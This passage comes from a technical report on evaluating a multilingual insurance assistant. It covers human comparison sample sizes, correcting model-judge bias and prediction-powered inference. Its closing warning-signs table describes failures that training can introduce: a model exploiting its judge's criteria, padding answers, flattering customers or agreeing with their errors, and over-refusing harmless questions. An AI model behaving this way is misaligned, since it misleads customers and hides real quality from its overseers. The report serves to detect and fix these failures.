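n = (1.96 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780.

A true win rate of 60% would take only about 195.

An average across languages can hide a failure. If the new model wins 60% of comparisons in English, 57% in Indonesian and 45% in Swahili, the average is 54%, with a margin of error of ±2. That looks like a clear improvement, but the new model is worse for Swahili speakers. The loss is clear with 800 Swahili comparisons, but with 100 the margin would be ±10, and the insurer couldn't distinguish the loss from chance.

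Moving the 2,400 test comparisons into training would enlarge the training set by a quarter but would probably add little, since even ten times as many pairs barely changed the win rate in Qi and colleagues' DPO experiments. Human labels are also harder to replace in testing than in training, where judges, ratings and example replies can substitute for them, because testing a model with the same judge that trained it can't reveal that judge's biases. Lambert likewise writes that evaluation by model judges still needs human labels as an anchor.

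Some developers have had to leave this gap open. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. All its tests so far have been in English and scored by model judges. Its developers require clinician review and a validated Swahili version before it is used in the field.

The reserve is enough for one full test of one model, because each new version writes new answers that need new comparisons. If the insurer split it among four candidates, each would get 200 comparisons per language. If all four were only as good as the current model, the best scorer would still beat it in about 54% of comparisons on average, by luck. It is better to choose one candidate with a judge or small checks, then test it with all 800 comparisons per language.

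### Correcting a judge's win rate

A judge could compare far more answers than the experts can. Suppose the Indonesian judge prefers the new model in 58% of 10,000 comparisons. The expert sample shows that the judge recognises 80% of the new model's true wins (its sensitivity, q₁) and 70% of its true losses (its specificity, q₀). So it also counts 30% of the losses as wins. If the true win rate is θ, the judge should report

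0.80 × θ + 0.30 × (1 − θ) = 0.58, which gives θ = (0.58 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.56.

This correction dates from 1978 and is known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator. It removes the bias but can add a lot of uncertainty, because the error rates are estimates too. With plenty of judged answers, the standard error is about

√[(1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀) / m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁) / m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

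where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of true wins and losses in the expert sample. The divisor is 0.5 here, so it doubles the error. With 200 expert labels, the corrected rate is 56% ± 12 points. The experts' own win rate on those 200 would have a margin of only ±7.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows when the correction beats using the same human labels directly. A judge equally good at recognising wins and losses must be at least 85% accurate, even when the two models are evenly matched. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

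The correction works better with an accurate judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on a scientific paper made similar points. On 164 pairs labelled for calibration, its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 97%, so the divisor was 0.84 and the correction added little error. The study then used the model on 65,704 pairs.

The insurer could also ask the judge for a graded score instead of a win or loss. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), calibrating graded scores against human labels gave intervals nine times narrower than this correction did. But the estimates were off by up to 14 points when the labelled sample had a different share of good answers from the test set.

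### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a more general way to combine a few human labels with many automatic ones. It works with graded scores as well as wins and losses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) writes a refined version as

estimate = human average on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's average on the test set − judge's average on the labelled sample).

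Suppose the experts prefer the new model in 55% of 800 Indonesian comparisons. The judge prefers it in 57% of the same comparisons and in 58% of 10,000 others, so the sample seems to contain slightly too many questions on which the new model does badly. The size of the correction depends on λ, which reflects how closely the judge tracks the experts. With λ at 0.5, the estimate rises from 55% to 55.5%. If the judge is useless, λ should be zero, and the estimate is just the human average.

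Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that when there are many unlabelled answers, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and automatic scores. The Indonesian judge's correlation is about 0.5, so it saves about 25% of the labels. The table compares the margins of error for this judge, assuming a true win rate of 56%.

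| Estimate | 200 human labels | 800 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points | ±3.4 points |
| Judge's rate with the Rogan-Gladen correction | ±11.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| PPI | ±5.9 points | ±3.0 points |

If wins and losses are equally common and the judge recognises both equally well, the saving is (2 × accuracy − 1)². That gives 38% for the English judge but only 6% for the Swahili one, so PPI saves least in the language where experts are hardest to find. Across the three languages, the insurer could save about 550 of its 2,400 test comparisons, or $2,800. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of comparisons from LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. The same formula gives a saving of about 13% for that level of agreement.

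Gao and colleagues tested PPI on six machine-translation datasets with human scores for every translation. They repeatedly hid most of the scores and estimated the difference between two systems using 20 to 200 human labels. PPI's intervals were narrower than those from human labels alone and contained the true difference close to the intended 95% of the time. Intervals based only on GEMBA, a model judge, contained it about 30% of the time.

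With very few labels, the standard significance test for PPI can overstate significance, so Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. They also advise giving both systems the same inputs. Using different inputs raised the variance of the human-only estimate by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

PPI also needs a labelled sample that resembles the test set. Suppose the true win rate is 50%, but staff label easy questions, on which the new model wins 70%. With λ at 1, PPI would estimate 60% with this judge. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 50%, because it takes only the judge's error rates from the labels. Those rates can also be reused for later models, whereas PPI needs new labels for each one. But reusing the rates assumes they haven't changed, which is doubtful once a model has been trained against that judge.

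*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends a simpler first step, using the judge's scores to help choose which questions people rate. The insurer could sort its test questions by how strongly the judge prefers the new model and draw some at random from each part of the range. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) adds that more of the human ratings should go where the judge predicts them poorly, in this case Swahili.

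### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Most likely with | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's score rises but the experts' win rate stays flat | AI feedback, rubrics | Return to the last version on which both improved, change the judge, and fix the criteria the model exploits |
| Answers get longer without winning more often | DPO, KTO, rubrics | Compare answers of similar length, penalise padding, or raise β |
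| The assistant flatters customers or agrees with their mistakes | Training on user ratings | Give the ratings less weight or drop them |
| One language gets worse while the average improves | Translated pairs, weak judges | Keep the old model for that language and add replies by native speakers |
| The assistant refuses more harmless questions | KTO or DPO for safety | Add harmless questions with good answers to the training data |
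| Answers repeat words or loop | DPO in a language the model writes badly | Add an SFT term for the chosen answer |
| Customers like the answers but the citations are wrong | DPO | Train only on replies that staff also sent |
| The figure is right but the explanation isn't | Verifiable rewards | Add a rubric for the explanation |
| The tone is right but the facts are wrong | SFT | Put the current policy terms in the prompt |

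A simple program can track length and repetition across all 500,000 monthly answers. Flattery needs a separate test, such as a set of 100 questions per language that each include a customer's mistaken belief ("My policy covers floods, doesn't it?"). Staff know the correct reply in advance, so they can mark each answer in seconds and reuse the questions for every later version.
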